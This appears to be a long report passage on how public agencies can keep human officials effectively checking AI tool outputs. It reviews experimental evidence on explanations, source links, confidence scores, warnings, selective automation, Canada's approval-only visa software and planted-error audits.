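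Even an explanation that people can check against the facts does not always help, as an experiment from Saarland University shows. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using an algorithm's suitability scores, three of which were far too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features affected each score. The charts for the wrong scores contained obvious clues to the error. In one, the applicant's final grade counted heavily against them, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade.

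Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores, although the researchers had expected the charts to expose the errors. The charts had little effect on how people treated the accurate scores. Participants who saw them also felt they understood the algorithm better. The result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it held when the researchers accounted for experience as recruiters, which about 40 percent of participants had.

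Another experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than its conclusions suggest. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether cars cost more than $15,000, with advice from an AI set to be wrong half the time. About half also saw an explanation of which features had influenced each estimate. People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But the researchers measured these attitudes after the task, so they could not establish whether the attitudes caused the switches. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making such switches was small (0.105) and could be due to chance.

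Medical studies are a little more encouraging. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but brought their confidence closer to it. However, knowing the subject does not fully protect people from over-reliance. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI's help, and written explanations led them to rely on it too much.

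### Feature weights or a payslip

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that these results were disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and most explanations do not make checking easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives an example from an earlier experiment, in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the summary. In their own experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes. Finding the way through a large maze is hard, but checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is easy, and explanations of this kind reduced over-reliance.

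A survey by Fok and Weld, cited in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), also found that in most applications, explanations did not help people and AI do better together than either did alone, unless they helped people verify the answer. The important factor is therefore how much time and effort it takes to check whether an output is right.

Two months into the tax year, a claimant's payslip might show £920 for the month and £1,840 for the year so far. A tool could mistake the larger figure for her monthly pay and recommend stopping her benefit.

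One possible screen lists feature weights: earnings +0.62, hours worked +0.15, household size −0.08. The large weight on earnings shows that income drove the recommendation, but it would be the same if the claimant really had earned £1,840 that month, so it doesn't help the reviewer find the error. To find it, the reviewer has to open another system and search for the payslip, which might take six minutes. Another screen shows the payslip next to the tool's figure, with the £1,840 outlined in its "year to date" box, so the reviewer can check it in half a minute.

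Under the earlier rule, the time a check takes can decide whether it is worth doing. Suppose that 1 percent of income figures are wrong, a check catches 60 percent of the errors, and each uncaught error does £400 of harm. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × £400 = £2.40. If staff time costs £30 an hour, the six-minute check with feature weights costs £3 and the half-minute check with the payslip costs 25p, so a sensible reviewer would skip the first and do the second. Over 1,000 claims, the first would take 100 hours and the second a little over 8.

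These figures are invented, and a real comparison of the two screens would have to measure the catch rate as well as the time. Participants in the Saarland experiment had the CV on the same page as the chart, and that was not enough. But they had to judge how much a good grade should count, while the payslip reviewer only has to see which box a number came from.

Feature weights can still reveal a fault in the model that an official would not find by checking a claimant's payslip. If the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits had seen nationality on a list of factors, they would have had a reason to question the whole model. That information is probably more useful to the people who approve and audit a system than to someone deciding one claim.

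### Links to the source passage

Links to source documents can help reviewers check generated text, just as a payslip helps them check an income figure. When a reviewer clicks a sentence in a summary, the screen opens the original document at the passage that supports it, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

Limited direct evidence suggests that showing sources reduces over-reliance. Kim and colleagues (2025) gave people a language model's answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier findings that highlights within the material reduce mental effort and help people judge whether an AI is correct. This suggests that a source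 link should lead to the relevant sentence rather than just to a 50-page transcript.

In the earlier example of a 12-statement asylum summary, adding references cut checking time by three-quarters. References also make errors easier to catch, and few other changes to a screen do both.

Links are much less useful against omissions. Perfect links from the blood-pressure sheet would have taken the rating specialist to the two readings it listed, but not to the third. A screen could partly make up for this by marking the pages the summary took nothing from, so the reviewer could skim them. Links may also reassure people who never open them. And a link can lead to a real passage that does not support the statement, and a hurried reviewer might not notice the mismatch.

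### Deciding before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021, in which people had to make their own decision first, wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, or click to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

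The dislike is unsurprising. An analysis of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. An agency that chooses the screen its staff like best may therefore choose the one that makes them think least.

An official who records a judgment before seeing the tool's answer avoids anchoring on that answer, and any disagreement becomes visible. The official may still abandon a correct judgment. In Matschak and colleagues' car-price experiment, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. Over 12 tasks, they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 1.0 times on average and from wrong to right only 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off.

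With a better tool, the greater danger is that people keep their first answer, as they mostly did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 yes-or-no claims alone and get 100 wrong, while a tool gets 50 wrong, and the reviewers' errors are unrelated to the tool's. The tool will be right in 95 of the cases the reviewers got wrong, and wrong in 45 of those they got right. If the reviewers reject 66 percent of the tool's right advice and 80 percent of its wrong advice, as people did in those datasets, they will correct about 32 of their errors and add 9 new ones. They will then have 77 errors, compared with 100 if they worked alone and 50 if they accepted every output.

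Douglas County's child protection teams worked this way, and a high risk score rarely changed their decisions. This routine protects against relying too heavily on the tool, though it may also waste much of what the tool offers.

The larger drawback is that the tool saves hardly any time if an official has to decide the whole claim before seeing the output. A quicker version would ask for an independent answer only on the point that matters most. In the payslip case, the reviewer could type in the monthly income before seeing the tool's figure, which would take less than a minute if the payslip were on the screen.

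### Displayed confidence

Some screens show a confidence score for each output, as a percentage or a colour. This should help reviewers focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong. The score takes almost no time to read and, unlike a general warning, does not make every output look equally doubtful.

In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Palod and colleagues explain that people could not tell right outputs from wrong ones within the same band of confidence. If a tool is 90 percent sure of each of 100 outputs, about ten will be wrong, and the score does not show which ones. By contrast, an experiment published in 2024 by Marusich and several of the same colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw information about an AI's uncertainty than when they saw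 only its prediction. The difference may depend on whether people have their own knowledge to rely on when the system is unsure.

All of this assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated. Suppose a tool marks 600 of 1,000 outputs as 95 percent certain, and a reviewer with limited time checks only the other 400. If the scores are calibrated, about 30 errors go unchecked. If only 80 percent of the 600 outputs are correct, 120 errors go unchecked. Without the scores, the reviewer might have spread the same 400 checks over all 1,000 outputs and found some of those errors. Scores that are too low lead reviewers to spend time on outputs that need no attention, and reviewers may begin to reject good ones.

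Xiong and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that language models asked to state their confidence were often overconfident, especially on tasks requiring specialist knowledge. Benefit rules and asylum policy both require such knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. An agency should therefore base the displayed figure on tests using its own past cases, not on the model's stated confidence, and repeat the tests whenever the software changes.

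### Warnings and short training

Warnings are easy to add, which may be why so many systems have them. They did not prevent over-reliance among the users of the blood-pressure sheets, the students in the 1999 flight experiment or the professionals who worked with the Joint Research Centre's biased AI. But none of these cases compared the same system with and without a warning, so we cannot tell whether the warnings reduced over-reliance at all.

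Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) made more direct comparisons, partly with logic questions from a law-school admission test. Researchers have since interpreted their results differently. Marusich and colleagues write that a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve how people relied on the AI, and that other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. Palod and colleagues write that the measures reduced over-reliance but did not make reliance more appropriate. If Palod and colleagues are right, people became more suspicious of the AI's good answers as well as its bad ones.

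A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" gives reviewers a reason to override more often but doesn't help them decide which outputs to override. In signal detection terms, it should shift the criterion (how readily they override) without changing sensitivity (how well they distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones).

Brief lessons seem to have the same weakness. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high-school students a short lesson about AI before they solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. The lesson did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, but it made them ignore more of the right ones. Kahn and colleagues' results from West Point cadets suggest, but do not prove, that longer education works better.

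A warning about a known fault is more likely to work. With a warning such as "This tool sometimes reads year-to-date totals as monthly pay", the reviewer knows what to look for and can check it in seconds. The agency has to know how its tool fails, and it has to remove each warning once the fault is fixed, because staff who see a dozen outdated warnings on every claim will stop reading them.

### Evidence against the output

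An ordinary explanation gives only reasons to accept the output, so reviewers have to think of objections themselves. A two-sided screen gives reasons for and against it. In the payslip case, it might show that the £1,840 appears on a document from the claimant's employer, but that her bank statement records a payment of only about half that amount.

Palod and colleagues tested this with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who had finished high school but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong. There were five groups of 25.

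| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The two-sided version was the only one to improve noticeably in both columns, but it is too early to rely on the result. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54 to 47 percent could easily be due to chance. People also accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided version than with the one-sided argument, and they found it helpful in 72 percent of responses, compared with 83 percent.

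A larger experiment, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), found a much bigger effect. It asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal social media posts and choose the law that each post broke. Like some official work, this requires matching facts to a legal category and giving reasons. One group saw a single highlighted law with a rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none highlighted. A third had no AI. Each person in the two AI groups judged one illegal post with correct help and one with wrong help.

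When the AI was wrong, 74 percent of people with the two-sided screen chose the right law, compared with 46 percent of those with a single recommendation. The two-sided screen helped most when the AI favoured a law close in meaning to the right one, the kind of error reviewers are most likely to miss. When the AI was right, 82 percent chose correctly with the two-sided screen and 87 percent with the recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. People also took longer with the two-sided screen, with a median time of 236 seconds compared with 204.

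Some of the 28-point gain may not have come from the opposing arguments. The two-sided screen did not highlight any answer, so people had no default to accept. The AI's error was also less blatant on that screen, because the AI erred only in that it gave stronger arguments for the wrong law than for the others. To separate these effects, researchers would have to add a group that saw a highlighted recommendation together with the case against it.

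If both differences are real, the two-sided screen raises the share of correct decisions by 28 percentage points when the tool is wrong and lowers it by 4.7 points when the tool is right, so it improves decisions overall only when more than about 14 percent of outputs are wrong. With a tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time, people would choose correctly in about 85 percent of cases with the single recommendation and 82 percent with the two-sided screen. An agency with an accurate tool might therefore show the opposing evidence only for the kinds of claim that the tool often gets wrong.

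Choosing the right law more often did not make people better at the rest of the task. Their written reasons were no better with either kind of AI than without AI. When the AI favoured a law that was too broad, 92 percent of people with the two-sided screen chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 82 percent of those with a single recommendation, though this difference could be due to chance. An official who picks the correct rule after reading both sides may still impose too harsh a penalty or send the claimant a letter that does not explain the decision.

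## Which cases should an official review, and which can the machine decide?

An agency can let an AI tool decide some cases alone and send only the rest to an official, which researchers call selective automation. The usual proposal is to send officials the cases the tool is least certain about, since it is most likely to be wrong on those. This helps only if officials decide those cases better than the tool would.

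### What people add to a tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which was better. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with using the AI alone, whereas adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 when people were better.

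One of the studies pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

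In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Most agencies organise review the same way. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain could easily be due to chance.

An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 newer papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone, though few of the studies had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them may explain it.

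### A rule for dividing the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky 2025, revised August 2026) works out which cases to automate and tests the answer. Suppose a tool gives a calibrated probability x that the right answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. If x is 0.8, the tool's best answer is yes, which will be right 80 percent of the time. If x is 0.3, its best answer is no, which will be right 70 percent of the time. The tool's accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.

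V(x) is the accuracy of people who see x and then decide for themselves. The rule is to automate a case if

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and otherwise to send it to a person. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the tool, because they could always copy its answer. Automation therefore improves accuracy only because people make mistakes in weighing the tool's answer against their own knowledge.

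To estimate V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 American adults in July 2024 to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants saw this estimate and could also search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3 percent).

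The averages were similar, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave even odds, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right about half the time. When the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by accepting its answer.

If the AI rates a statement 57 percent likely to be true, answering "true" would be right 57 percent of the time. People who saw that figure were right about 64 percent of the time, so a person should decide. For a statement rated 81 percent likely to be true, people were right about 79 percent of the time, so the AI should decide. In 1,000 statements of each kind, people would get about 70 more right than the AI at the 57 percent rating and 20 fewer at the 81 percent rating.

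In this case, the rule allows an agency to automate a decision at 70 percent certainty because people were no more accurate at that point, though an agency might hesitate to do so.

People did worse on these cases mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. When participants said a statement was certainly true, it was false 16 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the tendency to give the AI too little weight would have raised it by only 0.1 points. Participants also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident answer.

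Professionals may fail for a different reason. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The study also concluded that cases should usually go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

### Five ways to divide the work

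In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy. Automated statements count as taking no time in the table's average times.

| Policy | Accuracy | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, and show people the AI's probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases, and hide the AI's probability for the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
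| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. Compared with letting people decide everything with the AI's help, it was 2.6 points more accurate and took less than half as much of their time.

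Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This makes sense, because people learn little from a probability near even odds.

The researchers also calculated that if a statistical model had combined each participant's own rating with the AI's, 75.3 percent of decisions would have been accurate, hardly better than under the best policy. Combining judgments worked better in a medical study. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors. But someone still has to diagnose every case, so this approach improves accuracy without saving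 that person's time.

### What happens when the tool improves

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. With web search, the model was right 86.4 percent of the time. They estimate the best mix of people and AI would be right 86.7 percent of the time. That mix would send 13.9 percent of statements to people, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-4o. If people decided everything with the new model's help, accuracy would fall to 83 percent. These estimates assume people would respond to the new model's probabilities as participants did in 2024.

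Each extra right answer would therefore take more reviews with the newer model. For every 1,000 statements, people would have reviewed 455 with GPT-4o and got about 24 more right than the AI alone. With the newer model, they would review 139 and get three or four more right, or one for about every 40 reviews. If each review took half an hour and staff time cost £30 an hour, each extra right decision would cost about £600. That could be worthwhile for a decision about someone's home but not for a small fee refund.

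Some of the change is probably due to web search, which participants could use and GPT-4o could not. Without web search, GPT-5.6 Sol was right only about 80 percent of the time, and people would have added slightly more to its accuracy.

### Why public decisions are harder to divide

The Wikipedia statements had known correct answers, and a wrong answer harmed nobody, so an agency that uses 0.33 and 0.69 as its own limits could make serious mistakes.

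The basic rule treats all errors as equally harmful. Agarwal and colleagues note that it can be adapted to other aims, but the agency has to measure those aims. Suppose a wrongful refusal does four units of harm and a wrongful grant does one, and a tool gives each of 100 claims a 25 percent chance of being valid. Refusing them all automatically would be right 75 percent of the time but would produce 25 wrongful refusals, or 100 units of harm. Officials who are right only 73 percent of the time might make 10 wrongful refusals and 17 wrongful grants, which is less harmful at 57 units.

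The result could change if officials made the same number of errors but more of them were wrongful refusals. With 20 wrongful refusals and 7 wrongful grants, they would cause 87 units of harm. Granting all 100 claims would cause only 75 units, even though three-quarters of the grants would be wrong. An agency therefore has to know how many errors of each kind its officials make.

A tool can also be calibrated overall but not for every group. Suppose it rates 1,000 claims as 90 percent likely to be invalid. Of these, 900 come from long-term residents, and 92 percent of them are invalid. The other 100 come from recent migrants with incomplete records, and only 72 percent of them are invalid. The overall figure is still 90 percent. If officials are right 85 percent of the time in both groups, the agency would automate all 1,000 refusals under the rule. That would wrongly refuse 28 of the migrants'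 claims, whereas officials would make only 15 errors on them. The agency should test calibration separately for each group and keep sending officials the claims from groups for which the tool's figures are unreliable.

Any such rule leaves the AI's confident errors unreviewed. The best mix with GPT-5.6 Sol would leave about 133 errors per 1,000 statements. People would make roughly 50 of them, and the other 80 or so would be in answers that nobody reviewed. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, since the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found a wrong or ambiguous label in 12. Having people review the unreviewed statements would not have helped in this experiment, because people did worse than the AI on them. In an agency, though, confident errors can share a cause that an official would recognise. For example, a tool that averaged wages over a quarter,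 as Michigan's did, could be wrong with high confidence about everyone who lost a job mid-quarter.

Officials may also have information that the tool lacks. A tool may use a payroll record to put the probability that a claimant still has a job at 95 percent, while the official has just spoken to the employer and knows the job has ended. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that high confidence alone does not justify giving one party the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) finds that the benefit of combining people and AI depends on how much their information overlaps. The results of the Colorado child protection teams may count against automating high-confidence cases, since the teams knew about the new allegation and seemed to do at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone.

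An agency therefore has to estimate V(x) for its own officials. If they already see the tool's probabilities, the agency can make the estimate from past decisions, provided that someone has established the correct outcomes. V(x) may differ between an office that interviews claimants and one that reads only the file the tool has processed.

Automating the easy cases also saves a smaller share of officials' time than the share of cases it removes. If 60 of 100 claims take 5 minutes each and the other 40 take 20, automating the 60 easy ones cuts the total from 1,100 minutes to 800, a saving of only 27 percent. But the officials have more reason to stay alert, because if they receive only cases between 0.33 and 0.69, the tool's best answer will be wrong in about a third to a half of them.

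The law requires a person for some decisions, so an agency cannot automate them however accurate the tool is. In the experiment, the best alternative to automation was to show people the AI's assessment in every case. Showing it as one of three broad levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage.

### Automating approvals only

A common compromise lets software grant applications but leaves every refusal to an official. This protects applicants from automated refusals while saving time on straightforward cases.

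Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), does this with visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and extended the system to all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026). IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains the general process:

1. The software sorts applications by complexity, using rules that officers wrote or that machine learning derived from past decisions.
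2. It approves the eligibility of routine applications and sends the others to officers for a full review.
3. An officer checks every applicant for security risks and criminal history, then makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's approval.

The software cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC says that officers still approve most of the applications they receive from a similar tool for visitors who want to extend their stay.

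IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system made eligibility assessments 87 percent faster for simple visitor visa applications. That figure covers only the eligibility assessment, not the whole process. Officers still did the other checks and reviewed the complex applications in full.

Canadian software approves some electronic travel authorisations on its own, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. The European Union plans a similar system for visitors who do not need a visa. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects the software to approve about 97 percent of applications within minutes and staff to review the rest. The system is not yet running, and The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the EU has removed the planned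 late-2026 start date from its website.

Even software that never refuses anyone can affect who gets refused. As with the Dutch risk model, if one group's cases go to officials more often, more of its eligible applicants risk a wrongful refusal, even if the officials treat everyone alike. This could happen to first-time visitors in Canada, because one sign of a simple application is that the person has had permission to visit within the past ten years, and they cannot qualify that way.

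Waiting for a full review also burdens applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's impact assessment of the visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit. The assessment rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. Applicants wrote about a time-sensitive job offer and about wanting parents to visit before a baby was born. The posts do not represent all applicants, and the delays may have had causes other than the software. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* adds that people who are refused or delayed often cannot tell whether automated sorting affected their case.

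Wrongful approvals are harder to discover because the applicant has no reason to complain. IRCC therefore has officers fully review a percentage of the applications its software would approve. This lets the department check the software's approvals against officers' decisions, but it uses up some of the time the software saves.

### When a referral looks like a warning

If the software approves the easy applications, an officer who receives an application for full review may conclude that something is wrong with it. IRCC teaches officers that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. According to Das and colleagues, officers do not see the software's rules or analysis. They therefore cannot copy its reasoning, but they may still guess that it did not classify the application as routine.

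IRCC also uses a separate tool to look for patterns of fraud. The department says that, as a further precaution, it does not share this tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide individual applications, and that a two-step human process guards against refusals based only on a flag. None of these documents reports a test of whether the precautions work.

Officers can reasonably treat a referral as evidence that an applicant may be ineligible. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, and the software approves 700 people, of whom 695 are eligible, and refers the other 300 to officers. Ineligible applicants make up 32 percent of the referrals, compared with 10 percent of all applicants, but the other 205 people referred are eligible, so officers should still approve about two-thirds of the referrals.

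Agarwal and colleagues calculated what might happen if an AI automated only "true" answers and referred the other statements to people without showing its probabilities. They predicted that people would get 65.3 percent of the referred statements right if they allowed for fewer of them being true. Without this adjustment, the prediction was 61.2 percent. People can therefore make better decisions by taking the referral into account, at least when they know how common each answer is among the cases they receive.

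Officers can overestimate how many referrals are ineligible. They can also count the same evidence twice, an error Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. For example, if the software refers an application because the applicant has little money, an officer may treat the bank statement and the referral as separate reasons for doubt, although both rest on the same fact.

Telling officers what share of referrals they should expect to approve would address the first problem. The agency could also mix in some routine applications without labelling them, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does with its control cases. Officers could then no longer assume that every application they received had failed to qualify for automatic approval. Adding 50 of these to the 300 referrals in the example would increase full reviews by about 17 percent.

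## How can an agency keep reviewers checking, and what does it cost?

Once an agency has decided which cases an official will review, it has to keep that official checking them through months of mostly correct outputs. Every way of doing this takes staff time, which the agency has to weigh against the time the tool saves.

In the earlier example, the tool gave wrong outputs for 50 of 1,000 claims. If an official needs 30 minutes to decide a claim alone and 20 minutes with the tool, the tool saves about 167 hours over those 1,000 claims. If the reviewers perform like those in office A, they catch 20 percent of the wrong outputs, and the final decisions contain 60 errors.

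### Blind second decisions

In a blind second decision, another official decides the same claim without seeing the tool's output or the first official's answer. Reviewers who know that any claim may get a second decision have more reason to open the file.

A random audit of 5 percent covers 50 of the 1,000 claims and takes 25 hours. It contains 2.5 wrong outputs on average, which is too few to estimate a catch rate, and about one audit in 14 would contain none. If the office handles 1,000 claims a month, a year of audits would contain about 30 wrong outputs. The standard error of the catch rate (the typical gap between the estimate and the truth) would then be about 7 percentage points, but the software may have changed by then. The audit also protects few claimants directly, since it covers only about three of the 60 remaining errors.

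A second official may miss the same errors as the first. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier evidence that when one person misses a target in an image, a second person tends to miss it too. Shared misses make the reviewers' catch rate look higher than it is. Suppose reviewers catch ten of 50 wrong outputs, and the second officials can recognise only 30 of the 50, including those ten. The catch rate would then appear to be 33 percent instead of 20. Giving the second officials more time, and access to records that reviewers seldom search, would reduce this problem.

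Managers can also spoil an audit by picking simple claims or telling staff which ones it will cover, so a unit outside the office should draw the sample after the reviewer has decided but before the letter goes out.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have a more extreme version of the same problem, because screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

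Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fakes appeared in 2.9 percent of bags. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of these tests. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79 percent chance to about 85 percent. Scores on planted cases therefore predict performance on real ones but overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items.

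Planted targets may also make people better at finding the real ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked. It also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered planted targets through the task. In one of their experiments, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. The planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68 to 76 percent, without a significant increase in false alarms. In another version, where every planted target was the same letter, students found more real examples of that letter but not of the other.

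Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared having two people search every image with having one person search each image and use the same extra effort to search images with planted targets. When the targets looked like tumours and were easy to confuse with the background, people who were also shown planted targets found more of the real ones, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20 percent. They had become more willing to report a target, but their ability to recognise one had not improved.

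Only 14 students did the initial searching in that experiment. The planted images raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent, while 40 planted errors among 1,000 claims would raise the share of wrong outputs only from 5 to about 9 percent. Both the benefit and the harm would therefore probably be smaller than in the experiment.

### Planting errors in benefit claims

Forty planted errors give a much better estimate of the catch rate than a 5 percent audit. If the true rate is 20 percent, reviewers will catch about eight, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it would usually fall between 8 and 32 percent. That is precise enough to tell office A from office B, where reviewers catch 56 percent.

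Judging individual reviewers takes far more cases. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to be tested on about 100 fakes for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. That is enough to compare groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect a person's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 fakes on average. If ten reviewers share 40 planted claims a month, each needs about two years to reach 100. An agency can therefore use planted claims to assess an office, but seldom to discipline a member of staff.

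A planted claim must never lead to a payment, a letter or a debt for a real person. A benefits office could adapt the airport method in this way:

1. Staff copy a closed claim, change every identifying detail and attach a wrong output of a kind the tool has actually produced.
2. The copy carries a reference number from a reserved range, which the payment and letter systems reject.
3. Phone calls and requests for documents go to a test team that plays the claimant or employer.
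4. When the reviewer submits a decision, the software blocks it, reveals the planted error and removes the claim from the queue and the statistics.
5. Each day, someone outside the office compares the list of planted claims with the list of removed ones.

Attaching a wrong output to a real claim would be cheaper but riskier, because the claimant could lose money if the software failed to block the decision. Even if the software did block it, another reviewer would have to start the claim again, just as screeners have to re-examine the bag.

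Planted claims also have to look genuine. About one fake-threat image in six looks artificial, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. For example, a bomb may lie at an odd angle beside a laptop and belt that line up with the tray. In a test with 83 screeners, such misalignment made threats easier to find. The effect was modest. The researchers estimate that without it, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Reviewers could similarly spot a planted claim because it has no old letters or phone notes, and they may warn one another about a claim they have already seen.

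If an office planted only one kind of error, such as year-to-date totals misread as monthly pay, Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would get better at spotting that error but not at noticing others, such as a missing medical record.

Buser and colleagues report that some airports use rewards and penalties. But a reviewer who loses a bonus for missing planted errors, and nothing for overturning correct outputs, can protect the bonus by overriding more often. The agency therefore has to track false overrides as well, which the airport's data did not allow. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fake. Reviewers could likewise come to treat every suspicious output as a test.

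### Review times and override rates

Software can record how long a reviewer spends on a claim, which documents they open and how often they override the tool. These records cost little and can expose gross neglect, such as hundreds of approvals in a day, but they are poor evidence of attention. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the most accurate group of recruiters opened parts of the applications about as often as the other recruiters did.

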